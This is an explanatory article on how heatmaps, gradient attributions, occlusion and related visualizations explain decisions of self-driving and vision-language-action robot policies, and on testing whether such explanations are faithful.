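# Visualizing how an AI system processes its inputs to explain what a robot did

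## How a robot's network turns images and instructions into movement

Many robots and self-driving cars now choose their movements with a neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers fit to examples of good behavior instead of writing rules by hand. The trained network, called a policy, maps what the robot senses and any instruction it receives to its next actions. Because the policy's rules aren't written in the code, nobody can look them up there after an accident. Visualization methods are meant to recover some of this information by turning part of the network's processing into something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap (an overlay that colors each part of an input by a score for its influence on the output) or a dashboard of named concepts.

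Suppose someone tells a robot arm to pick up the milk from a table of groceries, and it picks up the soup. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in real arms when the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object. The two cartons may look alike on camera, or the word "milk" may have had no effect on the network. The word may also have reached the network's inner layers, but the arm still went where the soup had stood in every training example. Or the network may have sent the right command and the gripper slipped. Each cause needs a different repair, so an explanation should at least distinguish between them, and a visualization consistent with all of them explains little. A good explanation should also let someone predict what the arm will do if a colleague moves the soup ten centimeters, covers it with a cloth or rewords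 the instruction.

What a picture can show depends on what there is to picture, and that differs between the two main designs.

### A self-driving stack

A self-driving car runs a series of programs, only some of which need to be neural networks. Perception software takes in camera images and the returns from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and produces a symbolic description of the scene, including the positions of cars and cyclists, how fast the cars are moving, and the edge of the road. A planner then picks a path. In the Motional test cars studied in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), the planner was a neural network that scored candidate trajectories. A controller converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Rule-based systems run alongside these programs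 and can overrule the planner.

*Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that sits between an experimental planner and the car's wheels and makes the planner safe enough to try on a real car. The program fits a smooth curve through the planner's rough sketch of a path. It then projects other road users and the edges of drivable ground onto that curve and turns them into limits, such as staying left of a line or not passing a point before a certain moment. In the last step, called model predictive control, an optimizer searches for steering and acceleration changes that keep a simple model of the car within the limits and close to the sketch, while keeping the ride comfortable.

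On a private track, Heim and colleagues first had the program apply limits from the map but not from other vehicles. The safety driver had to take over twice because the learned planner failed to stop for the car ahead. Once the program also applied limits from other vehicles, the driver never had to take over. Those limits made the car brake, so a heatmap of the learned planner, however accurate, would not explain the braking. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a similar case involving a cyclist, in which a safety backup stopped the car.

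Backups do not have to be hand-written rules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent, AI-based onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. An engineer who wants to know why such a car stopped may have to explain two learned systems.

### A vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines perception and planning in one network, without producing an intermediate list of objects that an engineer could read. This kind of policy starts as a model trained on images and text, and further training on recorded robot movements teaches it to output actions. Two such models recur throughout the research. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same name, which has seven billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 970,000 robot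 demonstrations. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 ("pi oh five"), which controls two-armed mobile robots that have tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

From camera to motor, the computation runs as follows.

1. The model turns its inputs into tokens, the units that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) works on. OpenVLA takes one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and splits it into 256 patches. A vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers, and a small projector network converts that list into the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The instruction supplies the word tokens. π0.5 takes several camera images and also receives the positions of the robot's joints, written out as text tokens.
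2. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, partly from the token's own previous list and partly from those of other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Late in the stack, the activations at a patch of soup carton may depend on the instruction, on the neighboring patches and on the position of the gripper.
3. An action decoder turns activations into movement. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers that say how the hand should move. For each one, its developers divided the usual range of values into 256 bins, and the model picks a bin in the way a language model picks its next word. It manages about six actions a second on one high-end consumer graphics card. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later version that outputs continuous numbers without the bins. π0.5 has a separate set of weights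 for this job, the action expert, which produces a short run of movements (a chunk) in one go.
4. Motors carry out the commands, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again.

For that last step in π0.5, the network sets target positions 50 times a second, and simple controllers move the joints toward them, with no separate trajectory planning or collision detection. The robot's actions are easier to explain than the car's in one respect, because no backup system sits between the network and the arm. Explaining what happens inside the network is harder, because a VLA model has no equivalent of the car's symbolic scene, which an engineer can check for a missing cyclist.

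Each action changes what the robot senses next, so researchers judge a policy by its rollouts, which are attempts at a task from start to finish. They report the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Much of the evidence comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks with written instructions, in four suites that vary the objects, their placement, the goal or all of these. A high success rate on LIBERO is little evidence of why a policy succeeds. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out that policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO fail when someone moves an object a few centimeters.

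### Attention, gradients and denoising

Attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information. For a given token $i$, the layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ it may draw on, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

It then multiplies a list of numbers from each token $j$ by that token's weight and adds the results. Suppose an action token has scores of 2 for a soup patch, 1 for a milk patch and 0 for the word "milk". The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the soup patch gets about two thirds of the total weight. A transformer computes many such sets of weights in parallel in each layer, so anyone who draws a single attention map (a picture of these weights) has to choose among them or average them.

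A gradient measures how strongly a very small change in an input affects an output, for example how much the steering angle would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. For an output $y$ and an input $x_i$, the gradient is $\partial y / \partial x_i$, and a standard algorithm computes it for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the layers. Engineers use the same algorithm in training to find which way to adjust each weight, while many heatmap methods keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the inputs. Because a gradient only measures the effect of small changes, it can miss an important input. If a cyclist is directly ahead and the brake command is already at its maximum, brightening the cyclist a little barely affects the command, so the gradient is close to zero, even though deleting the cyclist from the image would release the brake.

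Denoising is how π0.5 and a growing number of other models produce continuous movements; the survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describes a general shift toward such methods and away from bins. The version in π0.5 has the name flow matching. In training, the developers take a recorded chunk of movement $a$, draw random numbers $\omega$ of the same size, and mix the two:

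$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The network receives the mixture together with the images and words, and learns to output $\omega - a$, the noise minus the recorded action. When the robot runs, there is no recorded action, so the model starts from pure noise. It estimates the difference and takes a small step in the opposite direction, and it does this ten times. For example, if the action is a single number, the noise is −0.3 and the suitable action is 0.5, then the difference is −0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 go from −0.3 to 0.5.

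Denoising helps when several different movements would work. An arm can pass a cup on the left or on the right, and a network that outputs the average of its training examples may drive straight into it, whereas denoising from random noise tends to settle on one side. Denoising also makes visualization harder, because the same image and instruction can lead to different movements depending on the noise, and whoever makes a heatmap or attention map has to specify which of the ten steps it describes.

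### Four claims that one picture can carry

In the example of the robot arm and the soup, an engineer shows a picture with the soup carton highlighted in red and says it explains what the arm did. This claim could mean any of four things.

- *This input mattered.* If somebody changed those pixels, the arm would do something else. This is the usual claim behind a heatmap, and hiding the carton is a direct way to test it.
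- *The model drew on this.* While it computed the movement, the action tokens took a large share of their information from the soup patches. An attention map shows this much.
- *The model holds this information.* The activations contain enough to tell that the instruction names the milk, or that the gripper is open. Researchers check by training a probe, a small separate model that tries to read the fact off the activations.
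- *This internal state caused the action.* Here somebody has to interfere. In activation injection, researchers replace a network's activations in one rollout with those from another and watch whether the movement follows. Grant and colleagues built their study around this method.

People easily move from one of these to another, mostly because the word "uses" covers all four, but one can be true without another. Jiang and colleagues could read the newly requested object from the activations of policies whose arms kept moving toward the old one, so the information was present but did not decide the movement. Attention weights and probe readings describe a run as it happened. Claims about influence and cause concern what would have happened after a change, so examining a single unmodified run cannot establish them.

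Some policies also write a sentence about what they are doing, such as "Slowing for the cyclist ahead." This sentence is another output of the network rather than a fifth kind of display, so it needs explaining as much as the movement does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, before and after extra training by trial and reward. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to the expert's even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The paper also gives a test that a rationale must pass to count as the real reason for an action. If "lane keeping" is overwritten with "turn right", the car must turn right. A rationale can match both the scene and the action and still fail this test, because the network may compute the action by a route that bypasses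 the text.

That is possible, but how far it holds varies between models. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found one model whose movements depend in part on the text it writes first. π0.5 is designed to work this way. Given "put away the dishes", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert works from that subtask instead of the original command. Such text is both an output and an input, and the same four claims apply to it as to a patch of the image.

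### The argument for relying on a display

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. For example, a heatmap that highlights a cyclist looks right because a human driver would have looked at the cyclist, but that doesn't show that the model relied on the cyclist.

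Faithfulness alone does not make a display useful for safety, however. The case for relying on one needs four premises:

1. The display reflects the computation.
2. What it shows moved the robot.
3. A person reads it correctly.
4. The reading lets someone act better.

Therefore the display explains the decision well enough for safety work.

Each premise can fail on its own. The braking car on Motional's test track shows how a faithful picture of the learned planner could still leave out what moved the vehicle. Even if the picture is faithful and shows the right component, an engineer may see the red soup carton in the heatmap and conclude that the network mistook soup for milk, when the heatmap is evidence only that those pixels affected the movement. A correct reading can also be useless if it comes after the collision or identifies nothing anyone can change.

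The last premise, that supervisors with the display prevent more accidents than supervisors without it, can be true even if the display doesn't reflect the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. It is still worth having, and it may be enough for a supervisor who faces the same situations every day. But safety work is largely about situations that nobody tested, and a display that helps through a lucky correlation gives no warning when the correlation ends.

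How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful everywhere, and they propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. An engineer deciding which training data to collect next can use a heatmap that misleads one time in five, because the next round of tests will expose the mistake, but that error rate is too high for someone who must certify that an arm will not strike the person beside it.

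## Heatmaps of the inputs that influenced an action

A heatmap explains one output at a time, such as the steering angle. This output is a number $F(x)$, where $x$ is everything the robot senses at one moment (pixel values, joint positions, the words of the instruction). The heatmap gives each input $x_i$ a score for its influence on $F(x)$. "Influence" has two common meanings, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

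Local influence is the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the effect of a very small change. Removal influence is the difference it makes to take $x_i$ away:

$$\Delta_i = F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_1,\dots,x'_i,\dots,x_n)$$

The value $x'_i$ is the baseline, which represents a missing input. Someone has to choose it because every pixel in a camera image has some value, and no value, including black, inherently means that the pixel is missing.

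The cyclist ahead of a car that is already braking fully has removal influence but almost no local influence. The reverse also happens. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that stays off until its input passes 10, so that $F = \max(0, x - 10)$. If $x$ is the strength of an obstacle reading and $F$ is the brake command, then at $x = 10.1$ the gradient is 1, its maximum, but removing the reading would only lower the command from 0.1 to 0.

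### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The simplest heatmap colors each pixel by the size of its gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers. A pixel has three color values, so they took the largest of the three gradients, ignoring the sign:

$$M_{\text{pixel}} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{\text{pixel},c}}\right|$$

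A small change to a bright pixel affects the output more than the same change to a dark one. Because the formula drops the sign, the heatmap doesn't show whether a pixel shifts the steering left or right.

Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$, keeps the sign and is meant to better approximate the effect of removing an input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. It therefore assumes the output changes linearly as the input goes from its current value to zero. For the obstacle reading it gives 10.1 × 1 = 10.1, about a hundred times the real effect. The product is also zero wherever the gradient is zero.

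Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follows the curve instead of assuming a line. The program blends the baseline $x'$ with the real input $x$ in many small steps, from almost pure baseline to the real thing. It computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance between the input and its baseline:

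$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As the reading rises from 0 to 10.1, the gradient of the brake command is 0 up to 10 and 1 for the last 0.1, so the score is 0.1, which is correct.

The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Engineers can use this as a quick check on the arithmetic, adding more steps if the computed sum is off. A correct sum doesn't establish that the method has divided the total sensibly among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify their division, such as the rule that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness,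 and they give four new sets of axioms that each identify the method uniquely. These results don't establish whether the axioms suit a question about brakes.

### Maps from the inner layers

Many steering and grasping networks are convolutional. They slide small learned filters over the image, and each filter's responses form a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Deeper layers have coarser grids and detect more complex patterns. Two popular methods build the heatmap from these feature maps.

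Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually starts at the last convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ cells, it averages the gradient of the output over the cells. The average is the map's weight. Then it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

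The program enlarges $L$ and lays it over the photo. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, $L$ was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so a distant cyclist might fit into a single cell. Setting negatives to zero makes sense for a classifier, where the user wants only the evidence for "dog", but less sense for a steering angle. If positive angles mean right, the map leaves out everything that moved the angle to the left, and an engineer has to run the method again on $-F$ to see it.

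VisualBackProp does not use gradients. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (*VisualBackProp*, 2016) developed it at the chip company NVIDIA as a debugging tool for cars that steer by camera.

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the one before it.
3. Multiply the two maps point by point.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next averaged map, and continue back to the input image. Then rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

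For example, if one row of the deepest map is (3, 1), enlarging it gives (3, 3, 1, 1). If the same row in the layer before it is (2, 0, 4, 1), multiplying the two element by element gives (6, 0, 4, 1). The deep layer shows roughly where the relevant patterns are, and the shallow layer adds sharp outlines.

VisualBackProp does not use the steering angle. It also ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the patterns detected by the convolutional layers into a command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) concludes that it is therefore hard to say whether the marked region contributed to the output. For example, if someone flipped the sign of the last layer, the car would steer the wrong way on every bend, but the maps would stay the same. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues prove a result about how much each pixel contributes to the last convolutional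 layer, but not about how much it contributes to the command. Even for that layer, the method leaves out the strengths of the connections, an omission they argue matters little when the filters are small.

### Hiding part of the input

Occlusion directly measures how removing part of an input changes the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the original version, which slides a gray square across the image, runs the classifier at each position, and maps how the output changes. When the square covered the dog's face in a photo of a Pomeranian and a ball, the classifier's most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The part of an image that produces the strongest activation can therefore differ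 from the part that most influences the output, which is a reason for caution with VisualBackProp.

For a robot, the natural score is the distance between the movements the policy outputs for the full image and for the covered one. If the policy produces movements by denoising, both runs must start from the same random numbers. Otherwise part of the difference comes from the noise, and the map will show influence where there is none.

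The size of the square also matters. A small square on the side of a truck leaves most of the truck visible, so every position may score close to zero even though the car stopped because of the truck. Hiding whole objects avoids this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers methods that score recognized objects instead of pixels, with the video game Ms. Pac-Man as an example. Gray squares are also unusual on a road, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an output may change only because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

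### What each map costs

| Method | Work for one picture | On a moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, gradient times input | One run of the network and one backward pass | Possible with spare memory, at a lower rate |
| Grad-CAM | One run and part of a backward pass | Possible |
| VisualBackProp | Averaging and multiplying activations the network has already computed | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Usually from recordings |
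| Occlusion | One run for every position of the square | Usually from recordings |

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues found that VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per picture on a laptop graphics card, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the layers by fixed rules. Today's policies are far larger than the steering networks of 2016. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, hiding each of its 256 image patches in turn would take around 43 seconds for one moment of one rollout, unless the computer processes several altered images at once. Integrated gradients with 20 to 300 steps would take roughly 3 to 50 seconds, even without counting the backward passes, so the arm would finish the movement before the heatmap was ready.

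A minute of processing per frame is acceptable in an accident investigation. But investigators need an exact record of the inputs, including the starting noise if the policy uses denoising, because they can't recompute the decision without it.

### Two sensors that see the same obstacle

Robots often have several sensors that cover the same area, so that one can fail without causing a crash. This is also where heatmap methods disagree most. Suppose a camera and a lidar each report how sure they are of an obstacle, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the brake command is

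$$F = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

Either sensor alone is enough for full braking, and both now read 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same function to show how gradients fail, and it's simple enough to work out by hand.

The readings sum to 2, which is past the point where the command levels off, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Removing the camera leaves the command unchanged at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and so does removing the lidar. An engineer who tried all three methods would find no sign that either sensor influenced the braking.

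Integrated gradients starts from a baseline where both sensor readings are 0 and raises them together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the command is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each sensor's gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so its average gradient is 0.5 and its score is 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the whole brake command.

These results are all correct, but they measure different things. The zero gradients mean that a little noise in either reading won't affect the braking right now. The zero removal scores mean that the car would still brake if one sensor failed, as its designers intended. But the car needs at least one of them, so someone who disconnected both because each scored zero would cause an accident. The scores of 0.5 give each sensor half the credit for the braking, compared with a scene in which neither detects anything.

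It is tempting to read 0.5 as "without the lidar, the car would brake half as hard", which is false here. It would be true of a car that averages its sensors, with $G = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. Integrated gradients can't tell these two cars apart:

| At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ | Either sensor is enough, $F$ | Average of the sensors, $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each sensor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Braking lost without one sensor | 0 | 0.5 |
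| Braking lost without both | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each sensor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two cars can have identical integrated-gradient heatmaps even though, when the lidar fails, one still brakes normally and the other brakes at half strength. To find out which car they have, engineers need to remove the sensors one at a time and then together.

A third design uses the less certain sensor's reading to set how hard it brakes, $H = \min(x_1, x_2)$, to avoid stopping for obstacles that aren't there. Sundararajan and colleagues analyze this function with readings of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the lower reading. The Shapley-Shubik method, which adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages the results, assigns half to each sensor. Removing either sensor reduces the output to zero, so measuring credit by removal makes each one responsible for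 the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of the first two answers is "somewhat subjective". The choice is easier for a maintenance engineer, whose practical concern is what happens when a sensor breaks, because removal addresses that question.

The computing time grows quickly when inputs are removed in combinations. OpenVLA's 256 patches form 32,640 pairs, and testing them all at six runs a second would take an hour and a half for one frame. Engineers therefore have to guess which inputs might substitute for each other and remove those together, such as everything from one camera, or one carton in every camera's view.

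### NVIDIA's steering network

The best-known early use of such maps on a real car was with NVIDIA's PilotNet, a convolutional network that received the image from a front camera and output a steering command, expressed as the inverse of the turning radius. It learned from images paired with the steering of human drivers. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied VisualBackProp to PilotNet, and a monitor in the test car displayed the map during the drive.

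The map highlighted features that nobody had programmed the network to look for. On a marked road, these were the lane lines and the bottom edges of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. Where there were no lane lines, the map highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge of the road. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, had never been in the training data.

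VisualBackProp skips the layers that compute the steering command, so the team needed separate evidence that the highlighted regions influenced the command. In 200 images, they took the pixels above a threshold in the map, added a 30-pixel margin, and shifted this region sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. They then shifted only the background, and finally the whole image. Shifting the highlighted region changed the steering command in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

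This is good evidence that the regions contained most of what PilotNet steered by, but weaker evidence about which individual objects mattered. A 30-pixel margin around a thin lane line makes a region many times wider than the line, and it may include the curb or a shadow next to it. The experiment also didn't compare these regions with others of the same size chosen by a cruder rule, such as taking every strong edge in the lower half of the image. The published curves are medians, so they would not show a few frames in which the car steered by something in the background. Later masking and insertion tests, which hide or reveal inputs in order of their score, compare methods more systematically.

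The 2016 work on VisualBackProp, which used other steering networks and recordings from the online school Udacity, has an example of redundancy on a real road. The left lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, and the highlighted region moved to the right one. A map of the earlier frame alone would have suggested that the network relied on the left marking, when it could evidently use the right one instead. In another image, from a sharp turn where the network's steering was about 20 degrees off, the map highlighted only poor cues. An engineer could use such patterns to decide which roads to record next.

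*Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) adapted the same method to a network with a memory for earlier frames. The network also received its own previous predictions of speed, torque and steering-wheel angle. A heatmap over the camera image can't show the influence of these inputs. If the car keeps turning mainly because it was turning a moment ago, the map will still highlight something on the road.

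### Joint positions, lidar and words

These methods of measuring influence work on any input that a network receives as numbers, not only images. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, applied three of them to policies that take a camera image together with the positions and velocities of a robot arm's joints. They added up the scores to find each kind of input's share of the total. The image's share was about 20% in a simulated reaching task, 60% when the arm had to insert a peg, 30% when it opened a door, and 35% when a real Baxter robot reached for a target.

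The shares also changed during each movement, with the image dominating at the start and the joint positions later. Kim and Choi attribute this to the training. At the start of every attempt, the joint positions contain little information about where the target is, so the policy has to rely on the image. A little later, the arm's position is enough to identify which of the practiced movements it is carrying out. When the researchers moved the target partway through, the image's share jumped again and that of the joint positions fell, which fits this explanation. An image heatmap from the end of one of these movements would explain only a minor part of the decision, though it might look as vivid as one from the beginning.

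The percentages depend on conventions. A gradient for a joint is in torque per radian and a gradient for a pixel is in torque per unit of brightness, so comparing them requires multiplying each by some amount of change. The methods of Kim and Choi in effect multiply by the current value of the input. A joint at an angle of exactly zero therefore gets no credit, however much the policy depends on it, and whoever calibrated the arm chose which position counts as zero. A more meaningful baseline might be the arm's average pose, or its pose one second earlier. Negative numbers are also a problem, because some of these methods assume that all inputs and outputs are positive, as in image recognition. Kim and Choi had to flip signs inside the calculation to handle joints that turn both ways.

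A lidar scan is a list of points in space. The gradient for a point's coordinates measures the effect of moving the surface there slightly, for example closer to the sensor or to one side, rather than the effect of removing the point. Setting the coordinates to zero moves the point to the sensor itself, as if there were an obstacle inside the car, so removal requires deleting points from the list, preferably all those on one object. The resulting scan is still unnatural, because if a parked van were really gone, the laser would hit the wall behind it and return other points. Many networks first sort the points into a grid seen from above. In that grid, zero stands for an empty cell, and occlusion and Grad-CAM work much as they do on a photo.

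The network receives each word of an instruction as a list of numbers, so a program can compute a gradient for each number and add up the scores for each word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a list of zeros as the baseline. They tested their method on a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for. It sensibly credited "how many", but it also showed that the model had learned to treat "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question because of an accident in the training data. A similar accident could make a robot reach for the soup whenever an instruction contains "please".

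With words, engineers can also choose between deletion and substitution. Deleting "milk" from "pick up the milk" tests whether the policy depends on the object being named at all. Replacing "milk" with "soup" tests whether the policy distinguishes the two, which the arms that kept reaching for the old object after the instruction changed failed to do. Recent displays combine several kinds of input. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), for example, stacks scores for the camera image, the words of the prompt and the robot's state.

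### Which output, and compared with what

A robot arm has many outputs, and each has its own heatmap. In *What's on Your Mind, NICO?*, Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to output six joint values so that NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot, could grasp a red and blue object. Grad-CAM explains a single number, so they chose the first shoulder joint. When they added a small red ball to the scene, it lit up in the heatmap along with the object, which they took as an explanation of possible grasp errors. Separate training runs support this, since networks trained with a red ball on the table made errors more than twice as large as those trained without one. However, the heatmap covers only one of the six joints, so it may not help if the hand misses because the elbow is wrong.

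To cover a whole movement, someone has to boil it down to one number. *STAR* (2026), which describes a way to steer a VLA model's internal activations while it runs, does this in two steps. It averages the $K$ actions in a chunk into one action $u$, and then measures how far $u$ extends in its own direction, holding that direction fixed:

$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad s = u \cdot \hat{u}_{\text{fixed}}$$

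The gradient of $s$ shows which pixels would strengthen or weaken the movement the policy has chosen. The *STAR* experiments computed what share of the gradient fell on the object the robot was supposed to handle. In the unmodified policy, the gradients were often weak on that object, or spread over the background and the robot itself. Because $s$ is an average, opposite movements within the same chunk, such as the hand going down and coming back up, cancel out and hardly affect the score.

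*DynaFLIP* (2026) uses Grad-CAM with a different target again, to compare vision encoders. Its score is the negative squared error between the predicted action and the correct one from a demonstration:

$$F = -\,(a_{\text{predicted}} - a_{\text{correct}})^2$$

The heatmap therefore marks the inputs that support an accurate action, which may differ from those that produced the actual one. The gradient of $F$ contains the error as a factor, so the scores shrink to zero as the prediction approaches the correct action. Rescaling every map to the full range of colors hides this, because even tiny scores then look strong. The map also can't be computed while a robot is working, because nobody has supplied the correct action.

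*Video2Act* (2025) also uses Grad-CAM to compare encoders, on images from the head and wrist cameras of a real robot closing a laptop and picking up a carrot. Two widely used encoders produced scattered maps that drifted from frame to frame, while the maps from the paper's proposed encoder stayed on the object. The paper compares the maps by eye on a few examples, and the steady maps count as better mainly because they highlight the object a person would look at.

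The choice of baseline can change a map as much as the choice of output. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from black, so a black car on a bright road gets almost no credit, even if the robot braked hard for it. Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores explain the output itself. In a dog classifier, an output of zero means that the network detects no dog, but a steering angle of zero is itself a decision to drive straight ahead. A steering network may well output a turn when given a black image.

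Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" To explain why the car braked on a familiar street, a good baseline is the same street without the cyclist. The scores then add up to the difference in braking between the two scenes. To explain why the arm took the soup this time, the baseline could be a frame from an attempt in which it took the milk. Choosing such a baseline takes more work than using a black image, but it makes clear what the heatmap is comparing.

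All these maps explain only a single decision, but a robot's mistake may develop over a hundred decisions. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) instead measure how inputs affect success in the whole task. They divide a successful rollout into phases according to changes in the robot's actions, and treat each kind of input in each phase as one unit, such as the camera images during the approach. They then interfere with these units and follow the effects through the rest of the rollout. They tested the later version of OpenVLA on 30 LIBERO tasks, and in 25 of them the most important kind of input changed between phases. Kim and Choi had seen a similar shift from camera to joints in much smaller networks. The method needs a successful rollout to define its phases, so it is better suited to finding what a working policy depends on than to explaining why a particular attempt failed.

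## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the decision

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heatmap as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output and nothing else. A map that highlights a soup carton in red could fail by leaving out the tray under the carton, if the tray also influenced the robot's movement, or by marking the carton when it had no effect.

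Researchers often score a heatmap by how much of it falls inside an outline that a person drew around the target object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that this outline shows where the object is, while the evidence a model relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere. Suppose a policy locates the milk by looking for the blue tray that the milk always stood on in training. A faithful heatmap would mark the tray and score poorly, even though it reveals the problem that the engineer needs to know about.

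An unfaithful map can also look good. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps of an image classifier with the output of an edge detector and found them strikingly similar. An edge detector is a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. On a kitchen table, most edges belong to things that people care about, so an edge detector's output would look like a convincing explanation of every grasp, even though it doesn't depend on how the robot chose what to grasp.

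### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. They took a classifier trained on a large collection of photos and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the layers nearest the output to those nearest the image. At each stage they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing them. These networks got more than 95% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new images.

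Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both experiments. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird in a photo stayed visible in the heatmap after many stages of scrambling, but the positive and negative scores stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its difference from the baseline, so the heatmap keeps shapes from the photo even when the gradient is noise. An engineer who displays only the size of the scores may therefore see a clear outline of a soup carton regardless of what the network has learned.

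VisualBackProp would fail part of this test by construction, because it ignores the layers that compute the steering command.

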